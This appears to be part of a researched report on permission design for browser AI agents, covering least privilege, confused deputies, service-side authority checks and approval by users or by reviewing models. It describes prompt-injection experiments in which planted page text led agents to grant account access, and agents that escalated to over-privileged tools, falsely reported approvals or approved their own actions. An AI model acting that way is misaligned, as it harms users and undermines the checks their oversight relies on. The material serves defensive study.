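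The ban on the three-part combination stopped the agent from publishing private code, but the budget did not stop it from reading the code. The issuer refused one pull request while the agent held the repositories and another after it returned them, because the code could still be in the agent's context. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their budget "limits exposure rather than harm", since a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend that the owner forbid irreversible actions or approve each one separately.

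The proposal has not been tested as a whole. The authors chose the numbers to illustrate the model and generated the example with a short simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. The guarantees also require that untrusted and sensitive material is labeled correctly and that the agent can act only through the issuer. An agent in Ana's everyday browser would break the second condition, because her cookies already give it access to her accounts.

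The ban could be inconvenient even if it worked perfectly. A programmer who wanted to move private code into a public repository would need either an exception or a trusted process to clean the code first. Starting a new session would not help if the agent had to read the same private code again.

### Whether models choose the less powerful tool

A visible cost reduces the authority a model uses only if the model responds to it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that models often ignore privilege when choosing tools.

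Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as business, healthcare and databases. In each, the model had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools had lower privileges and three had higher. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, a model might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also access email and files.

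The researchers made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and gave the model up to five turns. They counted a case as over-privileged if the model used a more powerful tool before trying every weaker one. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The figure of 30% therefore includes many choices made after something had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. This makes the finding more relevant to browser agents in one respect, because pages often fail to load and buttons often don't work. An agent that responds to each failure by using more authority will sometimes do so unnecessarily.

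Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later tested whether labels would help. They ran eight models on the same scenarios, adding a label to each tool that showed whether it could read, write or administer, and its privilege cost from 1 to 10. In a separate condition, they instructed the model to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error.

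The labels reduced early use of powerful tools on every model that had a substantial problem with it. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels describing response time, an irrelevant property, did not reduce early use. But most of the improvement came from models using powerful tools later, not avoiding them. In one scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels switched to a powerful tool after a single error. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, received an error from each, and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

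This reveals a weakness in the original measure, which ignores any use of a powerful tool after the model has tried each weaker tool once. In the new experiment, Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early by that measure in 18% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%. Every weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt, so none of those uses was necessary.

Combining the labels with the instruction raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. For five of the eight models, however, that share stayed below a third in every condition. A model could also avoid powerful tools but complete few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but without added guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it reported the errors and stopped.

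The exact rates warrant caution. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of cases in the first study and 12.9% in the second, which used a different tool order and ran the models differently. Both studies were simulations, and neither included the newest models. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but tested Sonnet 4.6. They also did not enforce any limits, so the elastic proposal's borrowed permissions and budgets have not yet been tested experimentally.

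It is also unclear how well labels would work in a browser. The scenarios give the model separate tools with different powers, whereas a browser agent uses the same tool to click "Cancel" and "Pay now". A useful label would have to describe the particular button, and the agent's developer would have to work out what that button does on a site someone else controls.

### Harm within a minimal grant

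Even if the agent chooses the best plan and receives only the permissions it needs, it could still cause harm. If the portal's upload form asks for the quarter's total sales, the agent might enter the wrong figure, either by mistake or because text on the page misled it. Ana authorised it to read the report and complete that form, and no smaller set of permissions would have allowed the correct entry while blocking the wrong one.

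Some apparent examples of this problem come from grants that are not specific enough in practice. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential for sending mail to anyone, so the mail service accepts a message to Bob. In another example, a user authorises one purchase and the agent delegates it to two other agents, each allowed to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Checking the recipient would prevent the first error, and a shared purchase limit would prevent the second.

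More detailed permissions cannot determine whether the agent has relied on the right information. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". This limits how much information the source can supply, but a "yes" could still send the draft outside the company. The system must also establish that the source is authorized to approve the release.

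Saltzer and Schroeder recognised a related limit in 1975. A person may need to give income information to a tax adviser but does not want the adviser to pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. The adviser needs the information for the job, so some control has to remain on it after the adviser receives it. Saltzer and Schroeder described computer systems with such controls as rare and incomplete.

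These cases suggest that least privilege is still useful for agents but not sufficient. Confining Ana's agent to the portal would keep a misleading page from leading it to her bank, but she would also need some way to check the figure before the agent submits it.

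## Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can hold exactly the permissions its task requires and still use them on the wrong target. The permissions come from the user, but the name of the file, account or recipient may come from a web page. A program that makes this mistake is called a confused deputy, a term from a 1970s incident in which a company lost its billing records.

### The compiler and the billing file

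*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in its own directory with statistics on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files there.

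The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks that might have prevented this and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but customers sometimes needed it to. It could refuse to write debugging output in its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to touch the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

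According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources". It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own licence for the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one applied. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, so that a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail, as it should. However, some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and the system also had permissions that did not involve files.

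The compiler's licence was also too broad, since it covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file. Narrowing the licence would have saved the billing records. But Hardy notes that the statistics file also needs protection. If a customer gave the compiler that file's name, the compiler would overwrite the statistics using a permission it needed every day. Least privilege reduces the number of files a confused deputy can damage, but a user can still misdirect it into damaging the files it needs to write to.

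Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

### The same mistake in a browser

Suppose Ana asks her agent to share the report with her accountant through the accountant's portal, but a comment on the page leads the agent to enter a different address. The agent acts with the authority of Ana's session, so the portal receives a valid request from her account even though the recipient came from the comment.

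If the agent could also open Ana's bank account, it would have too much authority, and she could fix that by removing the access. But the errand requires the agent to share files, so she can't remove that ability. Something has to check that the agent is sharing them with the recipient she chose.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) compares the problem with two older attacks on websites. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookies. Sites defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. An agent passes the check because it opens the real form and submits it.

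In clickjacking, a malicious site displays a genuine page in a disguised frame so that the user presses a real button without realising it. Sites can refuse to load inside other sites' frames, but this doesn't help if an agent opens the page directly. That defence assumes that someone who opens the real page and presses the button has chosen to do so.

### Hossen's experiment

Hossen tested how often planted text could make an agent give someone lasting access to its user's account. The experiment used two kinds of request:

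- **Consent grant.** Another company's application asks for access to the account, and the agent presses the approval button. The screen is modelled on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another.
- **Webhook registration.** The agent enters a web address to which the service will send the account's billing events from then on.

The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the consent tests, the user asked only for a summary of a page. In the webhook tests, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, without naming an address. The attacker could write only on the page the agent had been asked to read, which was on a different origin from the service. The planted text was a short note that presented the action as an ordinary part of the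 work and did not tell the agent to disregard its user.

Hossen tested the agents with no defence, with an instruction added to the prompt, and with a check by the service. The table shows the number of runs in which the service completed the action.

| Defence | Attack | Task that named the action | Harmless page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Written instruction (Haiku, consent only) | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
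| Check by the service | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 | 0 of 73 |

Of the 73 attacks that succeeded without a defence, 53 were consent grants and 20 were webhook registrations. The agents granted consent even though the screen described the requested access with a code containing the word "privileged", and one version asked the reader to review the details before approving. When given the same tasks with a harmless page, the agents never attempted either action, so the planted note caused them to act.

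Haiku's written instruction was that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that text on a page could not extend this authority. Seven of the ten attacks still succeeded, and one legitimate task failed. With only ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is wide, from about 35% to 93%.

The same instruction seemed to work much better on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. That version named the parties' roles in its addresses and marked the planted note as untrusted in the page's code. Hossen can't tell which difference mattered, because the two versions also used different wording. A real attacker would have no reason to label a note as untrusted, so tests on labelled pages could make a defence look better than it is.

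### Checking the request against the task

For the third defence, Hossen moved the decision from the model to the service. Before the agent opens a page, the system fixes an *authority envelope*, the set of specific actions that the user's task authorises. An entry for a consent grant identifies the application, the account and the type of access, and an entry for a webhook gives the exact address. A user who asks for a summary authorises neither action, so the envelope is empty. The service completes only those agent requests that match an entry.

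The planted notes misled the agents as often as before. In all 70 attacks, the agent sent the unauthorised request and the service rejected it. Some agents tried again, bringing the total to 103 rejected requests. The service completed the action in all 73 runs where the task named that action, so it was not blocking every request.

Another control tested whether the envelope was specific enough. The task authorised access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Haiku approved the page's request in all five runs, and the service rejected every attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all eight of its runs. If the envelope had named only the application, the service would have accepted Haiku's mistaken approvals.

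The check stopped the agents' requests, but the planted instructions still reached the user. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access. Ana might trust that advice because it came from her own assistant, and if she pressed the button, the approval would be hers. In two other answers, the agent wrongly reported that the access had been approved. Hossen therefore recommends that a deployed system show the user the service's decision directly.

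The check also makes some legitimate requests less convenient. If Ana asks an agent to finish whatever setup a guide lists, she has not named an address, so the service will reject even the correct address. She then has to repeat the request and include the address. The experiment doesn't show how often people would have to do this.

Hossen ran everything on a local test server, where the check was easier to implement than it would be on a real website. The server received the envelope directly and never asked the user to log in again before a sensitive change. The envelopes came either from the test's configuration or from a simple program that recognised two fixed forms of request. Software that interpreted ordinary requests would sometimes misread them, and the service would then enforce the wrong envelope. The service also compared the type of access with its own record of the pending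 request, not with the user's task. Hossen says a real envelope would have to specify the type of access, because the application requesting access chooses how much to ask for.

The attack rate would also vary outside the test. On the labelled pages, without a defence, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 4 attacks in 10. It completed none when the note was less direct and less prominent. The result of 73 out of 73 therefore shows that these attacks can be very reliable, but it is not an estimate of the attack rate for browser agents in general.

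A real service would need to identify sessions used by an agent and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages could not alter. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange both. An ordinary website receives only Ana's cookie, which identifies her account but not the agent or its task. For webhooks, the browser could perform the check itself, because the outgoing request contains the address. A consent grant is harder to check in the browser, because only the service has the full record of what the application requested.

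### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses Ana's cookie is impersonating her. The business software company Red Hat describes impersonation as an agent taking on the user's full identity and permissions. Under *delegation*, the agent has its own identity and receives narrower permissions from the user.

The difference also matters after a mistake. If Ana's agent shares the report with a stranger while impersonating her, the portal's records will show that Ana shared it. Microsoft warns that organisations often fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's or a mixture of the two. Their logs may then show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

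Microsoft recommends giving each agent a lasting identity and a named human owner. The agent normally has minimal permissions and receives more only during a particular workflow. Each service it contacts should check the agent's permissions again rather than assume an earlier system did.

A delegated agent should not give its user access that the user lacks. Red Hat prevents this with *permission intersection*:

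effective permissions = U ∩ A

Here U is what the user may access, A is what the agent may access, and ∩ means whatever appears in both. In Red Hat's demonstration, a user called Bob has access to finance and administration documents, while a summarising agent has access to finance and engineering documents. Bob alone can open three of the five documents, but through the agent he can open only two, the finance report and a public summary of a company meeting. Another agent has access to every department, but it cannot show Bob the personnel guidelines because he has no right to them.

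Permission intersection limits what a confused deputy can reach, but the agent can still choose the wrong target within those limits. Suppose Bob asks for a summary of the company meeting, and text in the meeting document leads the agent to open the finance report. The permission check will pass because both Bob and the agent may read that report. Preventing this requires recording which document Bob asked for.

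*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, adds the task to the credential. An agent might receive permission to read three named database tables for ten minutes. A person sets the limits for that type of task in advance, and the system narrows them according to what the user and the agent are allowed to do. The agent can ask for less access but cannot extend its own grant.

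The proposal also ties the token to a secret key held by the harness. Someone who stole only the token could not use it, and a planted instruction could not make the model reveal the key because the model never receives it. But the harness uses the key for any request it accepts from the model, so it must also check that the request matches the task.

### What OAuth and the Model Context Protocol provide

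Developers can already build parts of this system with existing standards. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another that works only with a particular service, resource or type of access. The new token can also identify the agent that is acting and any agents that passed the task to it.

Services have to interpret these records the same way. According to Silverlock, the `act` field identifies whoever is currently acting. Red Hat's sample token instead puts the user in that field and the agent in the main subject field. A service built for Silverlock's arrangement could treat Red Hat's token as if the user were acting for the agent.

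Another OAuth extension, DPoP, ties a token to a key, as Silverlock's proposal requires. The program must prove with every request that it holds the key. The proof covers the request's web address and HTTP method, but not its content. If an agent sends a message through a mail service and the recipient is named in the content, DPoP can show that the right program sent the request, but not that the recipient is correct.

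The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can use OAuth to control access to a tool server over the web. According to Silverlock, MCP's authorisation rules don't specify which individual tools an agent may use or what values it may pass to them. Developers have to add those checks to the harness or the server. Zhou and Zhang similarly describe the permissions in MCP and Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, as coarse-grained.

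### How a correct policy becomes too broad

The loss of detail caused the failure in Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary meant only for Alice. The system's policy recorded the content and the recipient correctly, but the credential left out both. The mail service could verify that the credential was genuine, but it could not detect that a message to Bob was forbidden.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a comparison between two sets. In simplified notation, it is

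α(E) ⊆ P

P is the set of effects that the approved policy allows, and E is the set of effects that the credentials and checks allow in practice. The function α translates technical operations into the policy's terms, so a request to the mail service becomes "send this content to this person". The credentials and checks must allow only effects that the policy also allows. In the example, P contains only the delivery of the summary to Alice, but E also includes messages to Bob, which violates this requirement. Blocking some messages to Alice would not violate it, but would make the system less useful.

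This requirement assumes that the policy correctly records what the user wanted. Hossen's experiment makes a similar assumption. It tested whether the service enforced an envelope, but a product would also have to work out the right envelope from an ordinary request, which the experiment did not test.

Some researchers have proposed credentials that preserve more detail. Zhou and Zhang's system, AIP, uses signed credentials to limit an agent to specific operations. In another system, SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credential and carries out only that operation. The mail example would be safe under such a system if the description included both the summary and Alice's address.

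Like elastic least privilege, these systems don't restrict an agent that can use Ana's cookies instead. To restrict such an agent, the website would have to support delegation too, or Ana would have to stop the agent from using her ordinary session.

### When the website objects

Even perfect delegation would show only that Ana had agreed to let the agent use her account. The account is also subject to the website's terms, and the website's operator may not want an agent to use it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether the user's permission is enough.

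Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly accessing customers' private accounts through its Comet browser and ignoring requests to stop. Amazon also said the system created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep customers looking at advertisements, which an agent does not see.

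In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop using its agents on Amazon. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Customers had given the agents permission, but Amazon had demanded by letter that Perplexity stop. The law firm WSGR notes that the judge considered it a close question. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

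On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* and returned the case to the lower court (Smith, 2026). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and described the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

This conclusion depended on how Comet works. The user's browser communicates with Amazon, while the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The judges were also concerned that a broader reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited the decision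 to the evidence in the case and acknowledged that the legal understanding of agents would change with the technology.

The same reasoning suggests that a court might treat an agent in a remote browser differently, because the company's own server would contact the website. Two agents could then do the same errand with the same permission from Ana but have a different legal status because of where their browsers run. The court did not decide that question.

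Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

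On 1 December 2026, a judge dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit against Perplexity but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The court has not decided whether those claims are correct.

The August ruling does not require websites to accept agents. Mondaq notes that companies may still restrict them through terms of service and technical measures. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to stop offering it for shopping on Amazon. Customers who tried to use it saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had accepted.

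Amazon says agents making purchases should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to participate. It told reporters that Meta's assistant, Muse, did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that passwords and payment methods stay in secure storage, where the assistant cannot see them. Both statements could be true, since a system can store a password for an agent to use without showing it to the model.

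Amazon has a commercial interest in the dispute, as Perplexity argues. Amazon told reporters that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. But there are also security reasons for agents to identify themselves to websites. A website can require a narrower credential for an agent, or compare the agent's purchase with the user's request as Hossen's test service did, only if it can tell the agent from the customer.

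Websites could also block agents more easily if the agents identified themselves. A developer whose product competes with a website therefore has a reason to let its agent pass as an ordinary customer, even if customers would be safer if the agent had its own identity. Technical standards can give agents a way to identify themselves but can't ensure that websites will accept agents that do.

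## Approval by the user or by a second model

An obvious safeguard against an agent sharing a file with the wrong person is to have it ask the user for approval first. Several browser agents do this for some actions, but developers increasingly have a second AI model review each action and involve the user only when that model flags a problem.

### What an approval should establish

A user's approval protects them only if they know what the agent is about to do, are free to refuse, and have the authority to allow it. Clicking "Allow" doesn't show that any of these conditions is met.

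Even an accurate prompt can leave the user without the knowledge to judge an action. Suppose Ana is asked whether the agent may enter an email address in the portal's sharing form. She can read the address, but the prompt doesn't show that it came from a stranger's comment. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. Other prompts are hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it examined involving agents and file systems. One prompt showed a routine command to run a setup script, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained.

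A user's choice matters only if a refusal has some effect. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Some products offer no choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent opened Gmail in that browser without approval, although ChatGPT required permission to open it elsewhere.

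Ana may also lack the authority to approve sending the report, for example if her employer forbids sharing it with outside services. If an agent clicks a consent button itself, as in Hossen's experiment, the service records an approval that the user never gave.

### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve" mode, for users with the extension's older "classic" side panel, Claude first shows a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. After the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again only about new sites and sensitive actions. For users with the newer panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's Cowork product, Claude shows no plan and asks before each action.

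According to Anthropic, "Automatically approve" was still the newer panel's default in late November 2026. If the model that reviews each action blocks one, Claude looks for another way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, the extension goes back to asking about every step. In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions.

Even if the user has chosen "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. If Ana chooses this option for the accountant's portal, the agent might therefore share her report there without asking again, unless the system recognises the report as sensitive. The user can revoke the choice later in the settings.

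Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting files and carrying out instructions from emails or web content. The last of these bans is much harder to enforce than a ban on a particular site, because the system has to recognise which instructions came from the page and which from the user.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about some of these protections. The permissions guide lists entering sensitive information among the actions that need explicit permission, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists it as prohibited. The guide also requires explicit permission for certain actions in every mode, yet describes "Skip all approvals" as never pausing to ask. Users therefore can't tell from the documentation what the agent will do when it is about to enter sensitive information such as a tax number.

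The newer panel keeps the user's choice if they switch to another mode. Enterprise customers have the classic panel until an administrator enables Cowork, and other users can switch back to the classic panel. Recent versions of Claude Code also start in automatic mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide.

### Chrome's confirmations

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes when Google's agent in Chrome asks the user for approval. Chrome checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and asks before the agent opens one. It also asks before the agent signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the password. The agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment, message or other consequential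 step, and either ask permission or leave the step to the user.

The check for sensitive sites works even if a page has misled the model, because it only compares an address with a list. But the list may omit some sensitive sites, such as an accountant's portal that holds tax records. Pausing before consequential steps covers more situations, but the system has to recognise them. A "Pay now" button is easy to recognise, but one marked "Continue" might also complete a purchase.

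OpenAI's Operator also used confirmations and refused some high-risk tasks. For sensitive sites such as email, it had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise actively, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such supervision makes it harder to approve an action without looking, but takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

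### How carefully people review prompts

This problem with permission requests long predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app. An agent can ask for permission far more often than an app that requests everything once.

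The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite for a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic states the rate without giving the number of users or the period it covers. Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

Neither figure proves that users were careless. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, seven of them harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those seven has the same 93% approval rate as someone who refuses seven at random, but the random reviewer stops only about half of one harmful request on average. The rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

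*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests better evidence that users are paying less attention. Reviews might get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or users might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Researchers can also plant errors and see whether users catch them.

Anthropic reports a test of how often users refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

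Fatigue may explain the decline, but most testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have had little reason to be careful, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making automatic review the default.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which used everyday tasks. Participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. It may have helped that there were few prompts and that they described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient.

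Some of the approvals in Yan's study may also have been sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The call was not part of the task, but a traveller might welcome it.

### Predicting the user's answer

A system could ask the user fewer questions by learning from their earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this for requests to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

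The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States, removed two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, never share it, or decide for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time. The predictor combined a language model, which received the person's earlier answers, with a method that found other people who had answered similarly.

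The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

People allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, though it would also have granted every request that people refused. Without the person's earlier answers, the predictor did worse than this, at 66.9%. Adding answers from one to four queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

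The predictor did worst on some of the most sensitive data. It was right 59.1% of the time about payment details, and most of its errors were refusals of requests that people would have allowed. These errors are more likely to interrupt a task than to leak data. However, the test excluded every answer in which someone wanted to be asked again. For banking tools, about half of all answers allowed the request only once, so the test left out many decisions that people wanted to make case by case.

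A model that perfectly predicted a user's approvals would also repeat the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task. A system trained on those approvals would treat them as preferences.

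### Replacing the user with a reviewing model

A reviewing model judges whether an action is safe or fits the user's request, rather than predicting whether the user would approve it. Google and Anthropic give their reviewing models different information to make this judgment.

Google's reviewer in Chrome is the User Alignment Critic. According to Parker, it checks each action the main model proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered web page, so text on a page can't influence it directly.

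Anthropic's automatic check in Claude in Chrome looks for risky actions and hidden malicious instructions. According to Anthropic, the check has access to the latest screenshot, and the company may keep a copy in its record of the check. A separate classifier screens incoming content for prompt injection.

Suppose a planted comment has led Ana's agent to enter a stranger's address in the portal's sharing form. Parker doesn't specify which details the critic's metadata includes. If the metadata omits the address, pressing "Share" will look like what Ana requested. If it includes the address, the critic could detect that Ana never mentioned it, but can't check the page to find out whose it is.

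The latest screenshot given to Anthropic's check could show the completed form and perhaps the comment that supplied the address, unless the comment has scrolled out of view. But if the attacker's comment is visible, it might mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. Google's critic is better protected from planted text, though the agent could still propose a harmful action that looks harmless in the metadata.

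In Claude Code, Anthropic chose a design closer to Google's. According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and the reviewer performed worse when Anthropic included this text. A browser may need a different design because a command to delete a folder identifies the folder, whereas a click at certain coordinates is hard to interpret without a picture of the page.

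Anthropic tested the Claude Code reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Its fast first stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in return for fewer interruptions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. For example, it might treat a user's request that Claude "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

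How much the reviewer helps against prompt injection is harder to measure. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without review, so the reviewer had little left to prevent. The evaluation used its own browser connection and did not test the safeguards in Claude in Chrome.

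### Fewer questions, and a new judge

The strongest reason to use automatic review is that people can give careful attention to only a few requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system would quickly use up the reviewer's attention on routine requests.

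In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, which suggests that the kind of question matters too. Some may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger, but they had probably read it. The newer Claude in Chrome panel has dropped plan approval, the kind of question that Claude Code users seem to consider most carefully.

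In another part of Yan's study, showing users fewer prompts did not appear to make them stricter. A model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 participants in this group approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% among participants who reviewed every action, though the difference may be due to chance.

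A third group set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Participants in all three groups reported high levels of control.

In Anthropic's test, the model blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. It blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the model allowed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the total only slightly, to 943.

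The main objection is that a fallible model now makes decisions that belonged to the user. Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser, including messages and purchases. If the reviewer wrongly lets the agent share Ana's report, she is still responsible for an action she never saw.

Users may not know that a model is making the decision. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions under a setting called "Needs approval". In one case, it created an email draft without asking. Users could not turn this off without revoking access to the tool.

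An attack that gets past a popular reviewing model might work against many users, whereas a tired user who approves the wrong action usually endangers only their own accounts. The reviewer may also share the agent's weaknesses. Google built its critic with Gemini, which also plans the actions, and Anthropic uses Claude models to check Claude.

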